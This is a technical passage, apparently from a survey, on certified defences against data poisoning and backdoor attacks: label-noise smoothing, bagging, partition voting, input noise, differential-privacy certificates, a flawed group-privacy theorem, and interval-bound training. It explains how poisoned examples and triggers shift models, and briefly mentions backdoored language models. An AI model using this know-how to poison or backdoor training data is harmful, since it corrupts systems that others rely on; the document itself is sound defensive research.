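| q = 0.475 | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

More noise improves results against large attacks but worsens them against small ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked their own classifier by flipping the labels whose weights push the score furthest towards the wrong class. On this dataset, accuracy under the attack was less than ten percentage points above the certified accuracy, so the certificates are fairly close to the true limits.

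Harder datasets need much less noise, because flipping only a few labels already changes many predictions. On Dogfish, the best setting was q = 0.0001, which certified 71.5% of the test images at 50 flips, compared with 55.7% for q = 0.05. At such a low q, certifying 100 flips requires proving that the other class has a probability below about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. The calculations needed high-precision arithmetic, and for even smaller q they became too slow.

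The method also depends on good features for the linear model. For MNIST-1-7, the features came from a neural network trained on the other eight digits. For all ten digits, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 features extracted without labels, and certified accuracy was only 57% even against a single flipped label.

### Training on random bags

Random labels protect only against label flips. Jia and colleagues use bagging, a standard technique that trains each model on a random subsample, or bag, of the training set. This also covers inserted, deleted and arbitrarily altered examples. To fill a bag, the defender draws k examples at random, with replacement, from the n training examples. The ensemble predicts the class that a model trained on a random bag is most likely to predict. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B that of the runner-up.

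Suppose the attacker alters r examples. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − r/n, so a bag misses all of them with probability

(1 − r/n)^k.

To compare the clean and poisoned datasets, imagine drawing the same k positions from both. If no altered example is among them, the two bags are identical and give the same prediction. The probability of any class can therefore change by at most 1 − (1 − r/n)^k. In the worst case p_A falls by this amount and p_B rises by it, so the prediction is safe if

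p_A − p_B > 2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^k].

For example, take MNIST with n = 60,000, bags of 30, p_A = 0.7 and p_B = 0.2. The difference is 0.5, so the chance that a bag contains an altered example must be below 25%:

(1 − r/60,000)³⁰ > 0.75.

The largest r that satisfies this is 572. The attacker can alter 572 images and their labels in any way without changing the prediction.

Jia and colleagues derive an exact bound from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For altered examples it gives the same result, so the simple argument is already the best possible for a black-box certificate. The exact bound is larger if the attacker can only delete or only insert:

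| Attack | The prediction is safe if p_A − p_B exceeds | Certified changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Altering examples | 2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^k] | 572 |
| Inserting examples | (1 + r/n)^k − 1 | 816 |
| Deleting examples | 1 − (1 − r/n)^k | 1,370 |

Deleting examples makes some bags impossible but creates no new ones, so the runner-up gains no bags even if all the lost ones favoured the winner. Inserting examples creates new bags that may all favour the runner-up, but the old bags remain in the same proportions. Altering examples removes old bags and creates new ones, so the attacker needs fewer changes. An attacker who can mix all three kinds of change does no better here than one who only alters examples, so the certificate for mixed attacks is also 572.

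Larger bags make the models more accurate but less robust, because they are more likely to contain poisoned examples. Even if every possible bag led to the same prediction, bags of 100 on MNIST could certify robustness to at most 414 altered examples. On CIFAR-10, where Jia and colleagues used bags of 500 by default, the limit is 69.

On MNIST, an ensemble of 1,000 models, each trained on a bag of 100 examples, had a certified accuracy of 91.1% with 100 poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, the certificates improved significantly when the base models used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. That result assumes the attacker has not poisoned the pretrained network.

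Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with an earlier form of smoothing that randomly flips the pixels and labels of the training set. On MNIST-1-7 with 50 poisoned examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the earlier method had zero. The earlier method's guarantee is measured in changed values, and one poisoned example can change 785 of them (784 pixels and a label), far more than the method can certify with 1,000 models. It was also slower, because it trains every model on the entire dataset instead of a small bag.

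### What a finite sample of models can prove

The figure of 572 holds if the defender knows p_A and p_B exactly. There are 60,000³⁰ possible ordered bags, so in practice the defender trains a sample of models and counts their votes. If 700 out of 1,000 models vote for the winner, p_A is probably close to 0.7, but it may be somewhat lower.

The certificate therefore uses a lower confidence limit for p_A and an upper one for p_B. Jia and colleagues compute these with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the binomial distribution of the votes directly. The lower limit is the smallest p_A that would produce 700 or more votes with at least a chosen small probability. Similarly, the upper limit is the largest p_B that would produce as few votes as B received, or fewer, with at least that probability.

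That probability must be tiny for all the certificates to hold at once. Dividing a total failure probability of 0.001 among 10,000 test inputs and ten classes leaves 10⁻⁸ for each limit. With 700 votes for the winner and 200 for the runner-up, the winner's lower limit is about 61% and the runner-up's upper limit is about 28%. The certificate then falls from 572 altered examples to about 370. With 10,000 models and the same shares of the vote, it would be about 510, so training more models recovers much of the loss but requires ten times as much training. The method abstains if the winner's lower limit is not above the runner-up's upper limit.

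Training more models can narrow the limits but never remove the uncertainty. Rosenfeld (2020, *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*) notes that a 100% guarantee would require infinitely many samples. To get a deterministic certificate, the defender must be able to calculate or count the votes exactly. The linear model makes this possible for random labels. Partition voting makes it possible for subsets of the data by replacing the random bags with a fixed set of partitions and counting every vote.

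Levine and Feizi argue that fixing the partitions has little effect on certified accuracy. They report larger median certificates for partition voting than for bagging on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, an altered example counts as two changes in their certificates and as one in those of Jia and colleagues, so this comparison understates how well bagging protects against altered examples. Unlike partition voting, bagging also allows the training algorithm to be random.

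### Adding noise to the inputs

In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) defend against backdoor attacks by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel of every training image. They train up to 1,000 models this way, each with fresh noise, and combine the models' predictions by vote.

Let δᵢ be the attacker's change to training image i, and ‖δᵢ‖ its length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The attack has no effect on the prediction if

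√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²) < (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.993) is about 2.46, and Φ⁻¹(0.007) is about −2.46.

The left-hand side is the total distortion of the entire training set. With σ = 0.5 and 1,000 models in complete agreement, the limit is about 1.23 at 99.9% confidence. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, turning one black pixel white gives a distortion of 1. Turning two black pixels white gives √2 ≈ 1.41, which exceeds the limit even if the training set contains thousands of images.

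The limit is so small because the noise has no preferred direction, while the attacker can choose one. The 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7 contain about ten million pixels, so the training set is a point in a space of about ten million dimensions. The noise typically moves this point a distance of about 1,600, but only about 0.5 along any one direction. An attacker who moves the point several times the latter distance in a chosen direction leaves almost no overlap between the distributions of noisy training sets with and without the attack.

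Training more models hardly helps. A limit of 2.5 would require about 24 million models, all in agreement. More noise raises the limit in proportion to σ but makes the models less accurate. The certificate also has to cover all the poisoned images together. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to r images, the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ/(2√r)) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

so with 100 poisoned images the longest certified trigger is a tenth as long as with one. Differentially private training avoids this dependence on the size of each change by limiting every example's gradient and adding the noise there.

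### What the noise certifies about backdoors

The certificate of Weber and colleagues compares two models' predictions for a test image that carries the trigger. One model was trained on images with the trigger and the other on the original images. If the certificate covers the trigger, both predictions are the same, so planting the trigger in the training set gained the attacker nothing. But the trigger could still fool both models, as in an ordinary evasion attack.

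The two training sets must also have the same labels, because the noise affects only the images. Many backdoor attacks both add a trigger to an image and change its label. In that case the certificate rules out an effect from the trigger but not from the false label. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still be vulnerable to label flipping.

The experiments fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the training data for MNIST (60 images) and CIFAR-10 (50 images), and on 1% for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The trigger had a length of 0.1. The table gives the results for a single-pixel trigger. The last two columns cover only test images on which the backdoor had fooled an undefended model.

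| Dataset | Undefended accuracy without attack | Accuracy with noise, without attack | Accuracy with noise, under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% |
| ImageNette | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% |

The noise reduces accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, partly because the defender also adds noise to the test image. A model trained only on noisy images does badly on clean ones. Fresh random noise at test time would weaken the bound, so Weber and colleagues use a hash of each trained model as the random seed. The same model then always adds the same noise, which makes the noise a fixed part of the model, and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, this method raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

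For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict the most common label among the training examples closest to x, Weber and colleagues showed how to compute the vote exactly, so the defender doesn't need a sample of models or a confidence interval. Certifying one input takes about 2.5 seconds. On Spambase, a dataset of emails described by 57 features, the method certified between 33% and 42% of the emails on which the attack had worked. On MNIST it certified less than 2%, because nearest neighbours work poorly on raw pixels.

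A complete guarantee against backdoors must cover the change to the test input as well. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a general way to combine randomness in training with randomness at test time. One version applies Gaussian noise to the test input of a partition ensemble. Suppose there are 100 partitions and the attacker inserts ten examples, so at least 90 models are unaffected. If a randomly chosen model, given a noisy copy of the clean input, predicts the winning class with probability 91%, the calculation has two steps:

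1. In the worst case, all ten affected models had always voted for the winner. The other 90 then contribute 81 percentage points, so they choose the winner 90% of the time.
2. Adding a trigger of length 0.76σ to the test input can reduce this 90% to no less than 70%. The winner therefore keeps at least 0.9 × 70% = 63% of the total vote.

The prediction does not change under the ten insertions and the trigger together. The same framework can also add noise to the training images, which certifies MNIST models against an attacker who slightly alters a limited number of training images and the test image. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies the idea to text by adding noise to both the fine-tuning data and the test input of a language model whose pretrained parameters may already contain a backdoor.

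## Per-input guarantees from differential privacy

When the spam filter's operator flipped each label with probability 0.3, changing one original label could make any given noisy training set at most 7/3 times as likely. Differential privacy requires a limit of this kind for the whole training algorithm. Cryptographers developed it to protect the people whose data a model trains on. It makes training almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without one person's record, so one poisoned record also has little effect on the result.

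A randomised training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one change and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Privacy with δ = 0 is called pure. With ε = 0.1, one change can then raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. A positive δ allows rare outcomes to exceed this limit. The same limit applies to predictions, because S can be the set of all models that classify a test input x as "spam".

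Group privacy extends the guarantee to several changes. An attacker's r changes can be treated as a sequence of single changes, each of which multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so together they multiply it by at most e^(rε). A positive δ also grows. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard rule, under which r changes turn (ε, δ) into (rε, r e^(rε) δ). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the second term exceeds 2 at r = 80, and the rule then guarantees nothing because no probability is above 1.

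The value of ε depends on what counts as one change. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) counts a replaced example as one change. Below, ε covers a single insertion or deletion, so a replacement has a privacy parameter of 2ε. In federated learning, where many users train a model together, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) counts everything one user contributes as one change, so its certificates are expressed as a number of malicious users.

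### A limit on the attacker's average success

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to limit what a poisoner can achieve on average. Their attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the random values that training will draw. The attacker wants to reduce some cost, such as the squared distance between the trained model and a model of the attacker's choice. If J(D) is the average cost after training on D, pure privacy guarantees that

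J(D′) ≥ e^(−rε) × J(D)

for every D′ within r changes of D. With ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least seven changes, because 10 × ln 2 = 6.93. The same argument limits how much an attacker can increase a loss. An average error rate of 2% cannot exceed 5.4% after ten changes.

The guarantee is weaker if δ is positive. Suppose the cost lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 on the clean data. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the lower bound reaches zero at 86 changes, whereas under pure privacy (δ = 0) it always stays above zero.

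Ma and colleagues also attacked two simple private learners, one that adds noise to the function it minimises and one that adds noise to the finished model. The attacks succeeded when they altered enough examples, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. The theorem's bound may therefore be loose, or stronger attacks may exist.

### From two probabilities to a radius

A limit on an average cost does not establish that the prediction for x stays the same. Liu and colleagues obtain a pointwise certificate by predicting the class that private training produces most often. They express the privacy guarantee through an increasing function K, and call the result an outcomes guarantee:

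P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ K( P(M(D′) ∈ S) ) for all D and D′ within r changes of each other.

For pure privacy, K(p) = e^(rε) × p. Because D and D′ can swap places, K limits how far a probability can fall as well as how far it can rise. As before, p_A is the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. After any attack within the budget, the winner keeps at least K⁻¹(p_A), and no other class has more than K(p_B). The prediction is therefore safe if

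K⁻¹(p_A) > K(p_B).

Under pure privacy, this becomes

r < ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε).

For example, suppose a filter has several classes, ε = 0.1, and 80% of training runs classify an email as "spam" while 10% assign it to the runner-up class. Then ln(8)/0.2 = 10.4, so the radius is 10. After 10 changes, "spam" keeps at least 29.4% and the runner-up has at most 27.2%. After 11, these bounds are 26.6% and 30.0%, so they no longer rule out a different winner.

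The bound in the example can be tightened, because privacy also limits how much the share of runs that do not predict "spam" can grow from 20%. After ten changes that share is at most 20% × e = 54.4%, so "spam" keeps at least 45.6%. This inequality raises the radius to 12. The certification theorem in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses whichever of the two inequalities is stronger.

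The defender estimates p_A and p_B by training many models and computing confidence limits, as in bagging. To find the radius, Liu and colleagues pick a candidate r, work out the privacy guarantee for r changes and test the condition. More changes can only weaken the guarantee, so a binary search finds the largest r that passes.

The defender can combine the models' predictions by voting or by averaging the scores they give each class. The outcomes guarantee has the same form for average scores. In the experiments, voting gave larger radii when the models were moderately confident about an input, and averaging gave larger radii when they were very confident.

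### Clipping, noise and random batches

To train a neural network privately, the defender repeats four steps:

1. Put each training example into the batch with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Use the noisy sum to update the model's parameters.

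Clipping ensures that an inserted example shifts the sum by at most C, however extreme its pixels or wrong its label. The example's size therefore does not matter, whereas it does in the certificates of Weber and colleagues. The noise makes a shift of length C hard to detect.

Random batches improve privacy because most training steps do not use any given example. According to *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024), a step with privacy ε on its batch has privacy ln(1 − q + q e^ε) on the whole dataset, where q is the chance that the batch includes a given example. With 60,000 examples and an average batch of 128, q is 0.21%, so a step with ε = 1 on its batch has ε ≈ 0.0037 on the whole dataset.

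Training takes thousands of steps, so the defender needs an accurate way to add up their privacy costs. Liu and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which compares two distributions with densities p and q̃:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln( average of (p/q̃)^α under q̃ ).

The order α is a number above 1 that the defender can choose. Higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under p than under q̃. The bounds for successive steps simply add up. If the total for r changes is at most ε, the outcomes guarantee holds with

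K(p) = (e^ε × p)^((α − 1)/α).

### The reported certificates

Liu and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the full training set for MNIST and another 1,000 for Fashion-MNIST. For CIFAR-10 they trained 500 models on subsets of 10,000 images, using a small network and the larger ResNet-18. Batches averaged 128 images. They compared their certificates with bagging, partition voting and the average-case bound of Ma and colleagues, using the same network design for every method. They chose the bag size so that bagging matched their method's accuracy at a poisoning budget of zero.

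On Fashion-MNIST, voting with Rényi accounting had a certified accuracy of 52.21% at a radius of 80, while the baselines reached at most 27.23%. Its median radius was 56% larger than that of bagging, and its maximum radius was 130% larger. On CIFAR-10, averaging the scores gave a maximum radius twice that of the baselines. These radii are measured by symmetric difference, which counts each altered image twice, so a radius of 80 covers 40 altered images.

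As with other kinds of noise, a larger σ increased the radii but reduced accuracy when there was no attack. More complex images tolerated less noise. Certificates based on Rényi divergence were larger than those based on (ε, δ). Liu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to more precise accounting and partly to a new group-privacy theorem, but the theorem is wrong.

### An error in the group-privacy theorem

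The theorem is meant to give the privacy cost of r changes directly, without the losses of the standard rule. It takes the known formula for one change and replaces the sampling rate q with

1 − (1 − q)^r,

the probability that a batch contains at least one of the r poisoned examples. The noise level σ stays the same.

Setting q to 1 exposes the problem. Every example is then in every batch, and the expression equals 1 for any r, so the theorem assigns 80 poisoned examples the same cost as one. But if the attacker inserts r copies of an example whose clipped gradient has length C, they shift the sum by rC. The Rényi divergence between two Gaussians with standard deviation σC and centres rC apart is

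α r² / (2σ²),

which for 80 examples is 6,400 times as large as for one.

If the noise were strong enough to certify a prediction against one example that appears in every batch, the theorem would absurdly certify that prediction against any number of changes, even replacing the entire dataset.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* traces the error to the proof's assumption that all r changed examples together shift the gradient sum by at most one clip length, C. Clipping each gradient separately ensures this only for a single changed example. The theorem would have the right form if training clipped the gradient of the whole batch, since the clipped total could never be longer than C. Even then, one example could reverse the total's direction and shift it by 2C, so the same guarantee would need twice as much noise.

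### Counting the poisoned examples in a batch

A correct bound has to consider how many poisoned examples a batch contains. If the attacker inserts r examples, this number k has a binomial distribution:

P(k) = [r! / (k!(r − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(r − k).

The k examples can shift the sum by at most k clip lengths. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, proves that the worst case is the obvious one, in which all the poisoned gradients have full length and point the same way. The defender can therefore ignore the millions of parameters and compare two distributions of a single number, measured in clip lengths:

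- without the attack, a Gaussian centred at 0 with standard deviation σ;
- with the attack, a mixture of Gaussians centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weights P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on.

A computer then combines the comparisons for all the training steps. This gives the best possible bound against someone who sees the model after every step. A poisoner benefits only from the final predictions, so the true limit may be higher.

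If every batch has a fixed size, each poisoned example also displaces a clean one and can shift the sum by two clip lengths. Schuchardt and colleagues cover attackers who both insert and delete examples, which makes both distributions mixtures, one for the inserted examples and one for the deleted ones.

The binomial bound also avoids a problem with the standard rule, which requires a tiny δ for one example to get a reasonable δ for a group. Ganesh considers 2,000 training steps with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and a target δ of 10⁻⁶. A calculator in the TensorFlow Privacy library, which relied on the standard rule, returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more because of numerical problems.

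With 60,000 training images, batches of 128 and 80 poisoned images, q = 128/60,000 and

P(0) = 84.3%, P(1) = 14.4%, P(2 or more) = 1.3%.

The theorem treats the last 1.3% of batches as if they contained a single poisoned image. To see how much this matters, take order 2, for which the cost of one training step has a simple formula:

D₂ = ln( average of e^(k k′/σ²) ),

where k and k′ are two independent draws from the binomial distribution. The theorem in effect replaces k and k′ with 1 whenever they are larger. For σ = 3, this gives:

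| Poisoned images | Batches with two or more | Cost per step from the theorem | Correct cost per step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.0000525 | 0.0000536 | 2% |
| 80 | 1.3% | 0.0029 | 0.0035 | 21% |
| 200 | 6.9% | 0.0141 | 0.0225 | 60% |

The error is small at first because q is small, so few batches contain several poisoned images. It grows with the budget and with the order, since higher orders give more weight to the rare batches that shift the sum furthest. At order 10 with 80 poisoned images, the correct value is almost 30% higher than the theorem's.

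The theorem can be corrected without counting the poisoned examples in each batch, but the resulting bound is far too pessimistic. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* proves a version that keeps 1 − (1 − q)^r and divides σ by r, because it assumes that every affected batch may contain all r poisoned examples. For 80 poisoned images, the privacy loss of each step at order 2 rises from 0.0035 to about 707, and no prediction could be certified.

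### Which radii are in doubt

The theorem is correct for a single change, so the error affects Liu and colleagues' Rényi certificates only at radii of two or more. These include the 52.21% at a radius of 80 on Fashion-MNIST and the largest radii on CIFAR-10. The proof does not rule out an attack at those radii, though one may not exist.

Fashion-MNIST also has 60,000 training images, and the comparison used σ = 3, so the table gives a rough idea of how much the error matters. At order 2, the correct privacy loss for 80 poisoned images equals the value the theorem gives for about 89. The corrected accuracy at 80 would therefore be roughly the published accuracy at 89, or at a somewhat larger radius if a higher order gave the best certificate. The method may well still outperform the baselines, but confirming this requires recomputing the certificates.

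The (ε, δ) certificates may be unaffected. Liu and colleagues leave extending their proof to (ε, δ) privacy for future work, which suggests that those certificates used the standard rule. However, their description of the algorithm relies on the new theorem for group privacy in general.

In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the same five researchers later applied the outcomes guarantee to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded episodes of a task. They certify both the agent's action in a given situation and its average reward. For the Atari game Freeway, they report that poisoning 7.17% of the episodes cannot halve the reward, while an earlier method based on partitions could guarantee this only up to 0.008%. The main text does not revisit the group-privacy theorem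 or specify which group-privacy bound produced these figures.

The choice of bound could matter much more here than for images, because the dataset has only 976 episodes. If batches average 32 episodes and the attacker has poisoned 70, about 67% of batches contain two or more poisoned episodes. A bound that counted only one poisoned episode in each of these batches would greatly understate the attacker's influence.

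### What correct accounting can certify

The binomial bound can give large certificates without relying on the faulty theorem. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* applies it to networks trained with σ = 3 and batches of 128 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For a budget of r, the calculation covers r + 1 cases, from r deletions and no insertions to r insertions and no deletions. Bounding each case separately gives larger certificates than using one bound for all of them. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than with the Rényi method of Liu and colleagues, which loses precision when it converts divergences into probabilities.

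The networks start from parameters pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificates assume that the attacker has not poisoned ImageNet. Training keeps the networks' normalisation constants fixed. If these constants depended on the current batch, one poisoned image could alter the gradients of every other image in the batch, and clipping would no longer limit its influence to one clip length.

With this much noise and such a low sampling rate, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q. Over T steps, the condition for a safe prediction is then roughly

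r < (σ / (2q√T)) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

the same form as the certificate for noisy images, but with the attack measured in examples instead of pixel changes. If 1,000 models all agree, the expression in brackets is about 4.92 at 99.9% confidence. For 60,000 training images, σ = 3 and batches of 128, the largest possible radius is then:

| Passes through the training data | Training steps | Largest radius |
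|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 | about 160 |
| 4 | 1,875 | about 80 |
| 8 | 3,750 | about 56 |

These figures are slightly optimistic because the approximation ignores the variation in k. Even so, they show why private training is hard to tune for robustness. Longer training may make the models more accurate, but quadrupling the number of steps halves the radius. Doubling the noise doubles the radius, but only if the models still agree.

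Computation is another obstacle. Liu and colleagues train each of the 1,000 models in their MNIST ensemble on the full dataset, so they process each example about 1,000 times per pass, compared with once in partition voting. They expect the method to be practical only for systems in which an attack would be especially harmful.

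## Bounding the training computation itself

Most of the defences described so far train many models and combine their votes. A defender can instead train one model in the ordinary way and calculate how far poisoned data could have changed it. The resulting certificate is white-box, because the calculation uses the details of the training algorithm as well as the model's outputs.

The calculation is easy when there is hardly any training to analyse, as with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which only stores the training examples. An inserted example can push one member out of the k closest to x and a deletion can let a new one in, so each change reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If k is 11 and the vote is nine to two, the prediction withstands three changes. Decision trees are harder to certify, and Drews and colleagues' Antidote does so by tracking a set of possible training outcomes.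 Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* and found white-box certificates only for these two kinds of model and for naive Bayes classifiers.

Neural networks are harder to certify because they learn through a long series of small updates. A poisoned example changes the parameters at one update, and every later update starts from the changed parameters.

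### Following one run with intervals

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, extended Antidote's basic idea to gradient descent. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval for each parameter of the network. The intervals together form a box that contains every set of parameters that training could have reached from any dataset within the budget. At the start the box is a single point, because the attacker cannot change the initial parameters. Each update then has four steps:

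1. Bound the network's output for each example in the batch, allowing every parameter to lie anywhere in its interval.
2. Work backwards through the network to bound the gradient of each example's loss.
3. Bound the average gradient of the batch, allowing for the worst n poisoned examples.
4. Multiply this bound by the learning rate and subtract it from the parameter intervals.

The calculations use interval arithmetic. For example, if a weight lies between 1 and 2 and an input value lies between −1 and 3, their product lies between −2 and 6.

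A model with a single parameter θ shows how an update works. Suppose θ estimates the average of ten labels, all equal to 0, and the attacker may change one label by up to 1. Training starts at θ = 0 and uses all ten labels at every step. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for a label y is θ − y. At the first step, the nine clean labels have a gradient of 0 and the poisoned one has a gradient between −1 and 1, so the average gradient is between −0.1 and 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ is between −0.01 and 0.01 after the update.

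At the second step, θ could be anywhere in that interval, so the average gradient lies between −0.11 and 0.11. To get the new lower limit for θ, the method subtracts the highest possible gradient from the lowest possible θ:

−0.01 − 0.1 × 0.11 = −0.021.

But the gradient is highest when θ is high, so this combination can't occur. The true limit is −0.019. The discrepancy is small after two steps, but it grows exponentially:

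| Training steps | True range of θ | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.010 | ±0.010 |
| 10 | ±0.065 | ±0.159 |
| 20 | ±0.088 | ±0.573 |
| 50 | ±0.099 | ±11.6 |

Training pulls θ back towards the average of the labels, so the attacker's influence levels off. But interval arithmetic treats θ and its gradient as if they varied independently, so the same update widens the bounds on θ.

Larger batches tighten the bound because each poisoned example makes up a smaller share of the average. With 1,000 labels instead of ten, the bound after 50 steps would be ±0.116. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

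### Clipping and the choice of poisoned examples

If the attacker can replace an example entirely, its label could be arbitrarily large, so no finite interval would contain every possible result. The defender therefore has to clip the gradients. Private training shortens the whole gradient if it is too long. Abstract Gradient Training instead clips each coordinate to between −κ and κ, which suits interval arithmetic better, and it does not add noise as private training does.

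The method bounds the average gradient of a batch of b examples one parameter at a time. For the upper bound, it sums the b − n largest upper bounds among the clean examples, adds nκ for the n replacements, and divides by b. For the lower bound, it sums the b − n smallest lower bounds, subtracts nκ, and divides by b. If the attacker can only alter examples slightly or flip labels, a poisoned example's gradient already has finite bounds, so the defender can certify an ordinary training run without clipping.

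This step overestimates the attacker in two ways. First, it chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker must poison the same n examples for all of them. Second, it lets the attacker poison n new examples in every batch, because all n could fall in any one batch, although the certificate covers only n in the whole dataset. *Abstract Gradient Training*, the 2025 paper that extends the method, suggests a less pessimistic count for an attacker who does not know the order of the data. If the poisoned examples are spread randomly over the batches, few batches are likely to contain much more than their share. With this count, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

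All these certificates assume that the initialisation, the order of examples, and settings such as the learning rate are fixed. A poisoned example must replace the original in the same batch. The guarantee does not cover an inserted example that pushes later ones into different batches.

### From a box of parameters to a prediction

To certify a prediction, the defender bounds the network's score for each class over the whole box. The prediction is safe if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. For example, suppose a linear classifier has two weights, one between 0.8 and 1.2 and the other between −0.5 and −0.1. For an input with feature values 2 and 1, the score is at least

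0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.1,

so it is positive for every model in the box.

The box that bounds the trained parameters doesn't depend on the test input, so one training run is enough to certify any number of predictions. The defender can also use it to bound the average loss on a test set, even for a neural network, where the argument of Steinhardt and colleagues fails. For backdoors, the defender also replaces the test input with an interval wide enough to contain every permitted trigger.

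Interval arithmetic needs at most about four times as much computation as the ordinary calculation, and training with bounds usually took less than twice as long as training without them. Sosnin and colleagues also adapted CROWN, a method that bounds a network's outputs with linear functions of its inputs. CROWN gave narrower parameter intervals for deep networks, but interval arithmetic was sometimes better for shallow, wide ones. In the other experiments they computed both bounds for each quantity and kept the tighter one.

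### What interval bounds can certify

The method works best for regression and for problems with two classes. Sosnin and colleagues used batches of 10,000 to train a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons to predict household electricity use. They obtained useful bounds on its squared error even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds, and a higher learning rate made the bounds loosen faster.

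Sosnin and colleagues tested fine-tuning on data from an untrusted source, using a network that classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They pretrained it without the rarest abnormality, drusen, then trained only its final layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. The fine-tuned model's certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy as long as the attacker mislabelled fewer than about 600 scans in each batch, or 20% of the drusen scans.

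The same network was much more vulnerable to backdoors. Changing each pixel of the test image by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%, even without poisoning. Most of the weakness therefore came from the network's sensitivity to its input, or from the bounds on that sensitivity, so better bounds on the training process would not have removed it.

In another experiment, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They trained the final layers on a video with difficult lighting and assumed that the attacker could alter some of the recorded angles. The bound on the squared error rose with the number of altered angles and depended strongly on how far the attacker could shift each one. In both fine-tuning experiments, they assumed that the attacker did not poison the pretraining data.

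Results for ten classes were weaker because the bounds on the usual multi-class loss function are especially loose. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues first compressed the images to 32 features, which is safe against an attacker who can only flip labels. They certified higher accuracy than Rosenfeld and colleagues for a small number of flips, but Levine and Feizi's partition voting did better at every budget. Partition voting used 3,000 models and about 20 hours of training, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

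### How much tighter can the bounds be?

An exact calculation would track which parameters and gradients can occur together. *Abstract Gradient Training* measures the difference on a small problem with 128 training points in two interlocking crescents. The classifier is an SVM with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps, and the attacker may flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ten parameter intervals.

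| Method | Steps analysed together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 1 | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Interval arithmetic gives intervals 22 times as wide as the exact ones. Exact constraints on each separate step help much less than exact constraints on the whole run, because the stepwise method still replaces the set of possible parameters with a box after each step. With only 128 possible flips, it was also easy to check the exact intervals for the whole run by training on every poisoned dataset. For every parameter, at least one flip reached the lower end of the interval and at least one reached the upper end.

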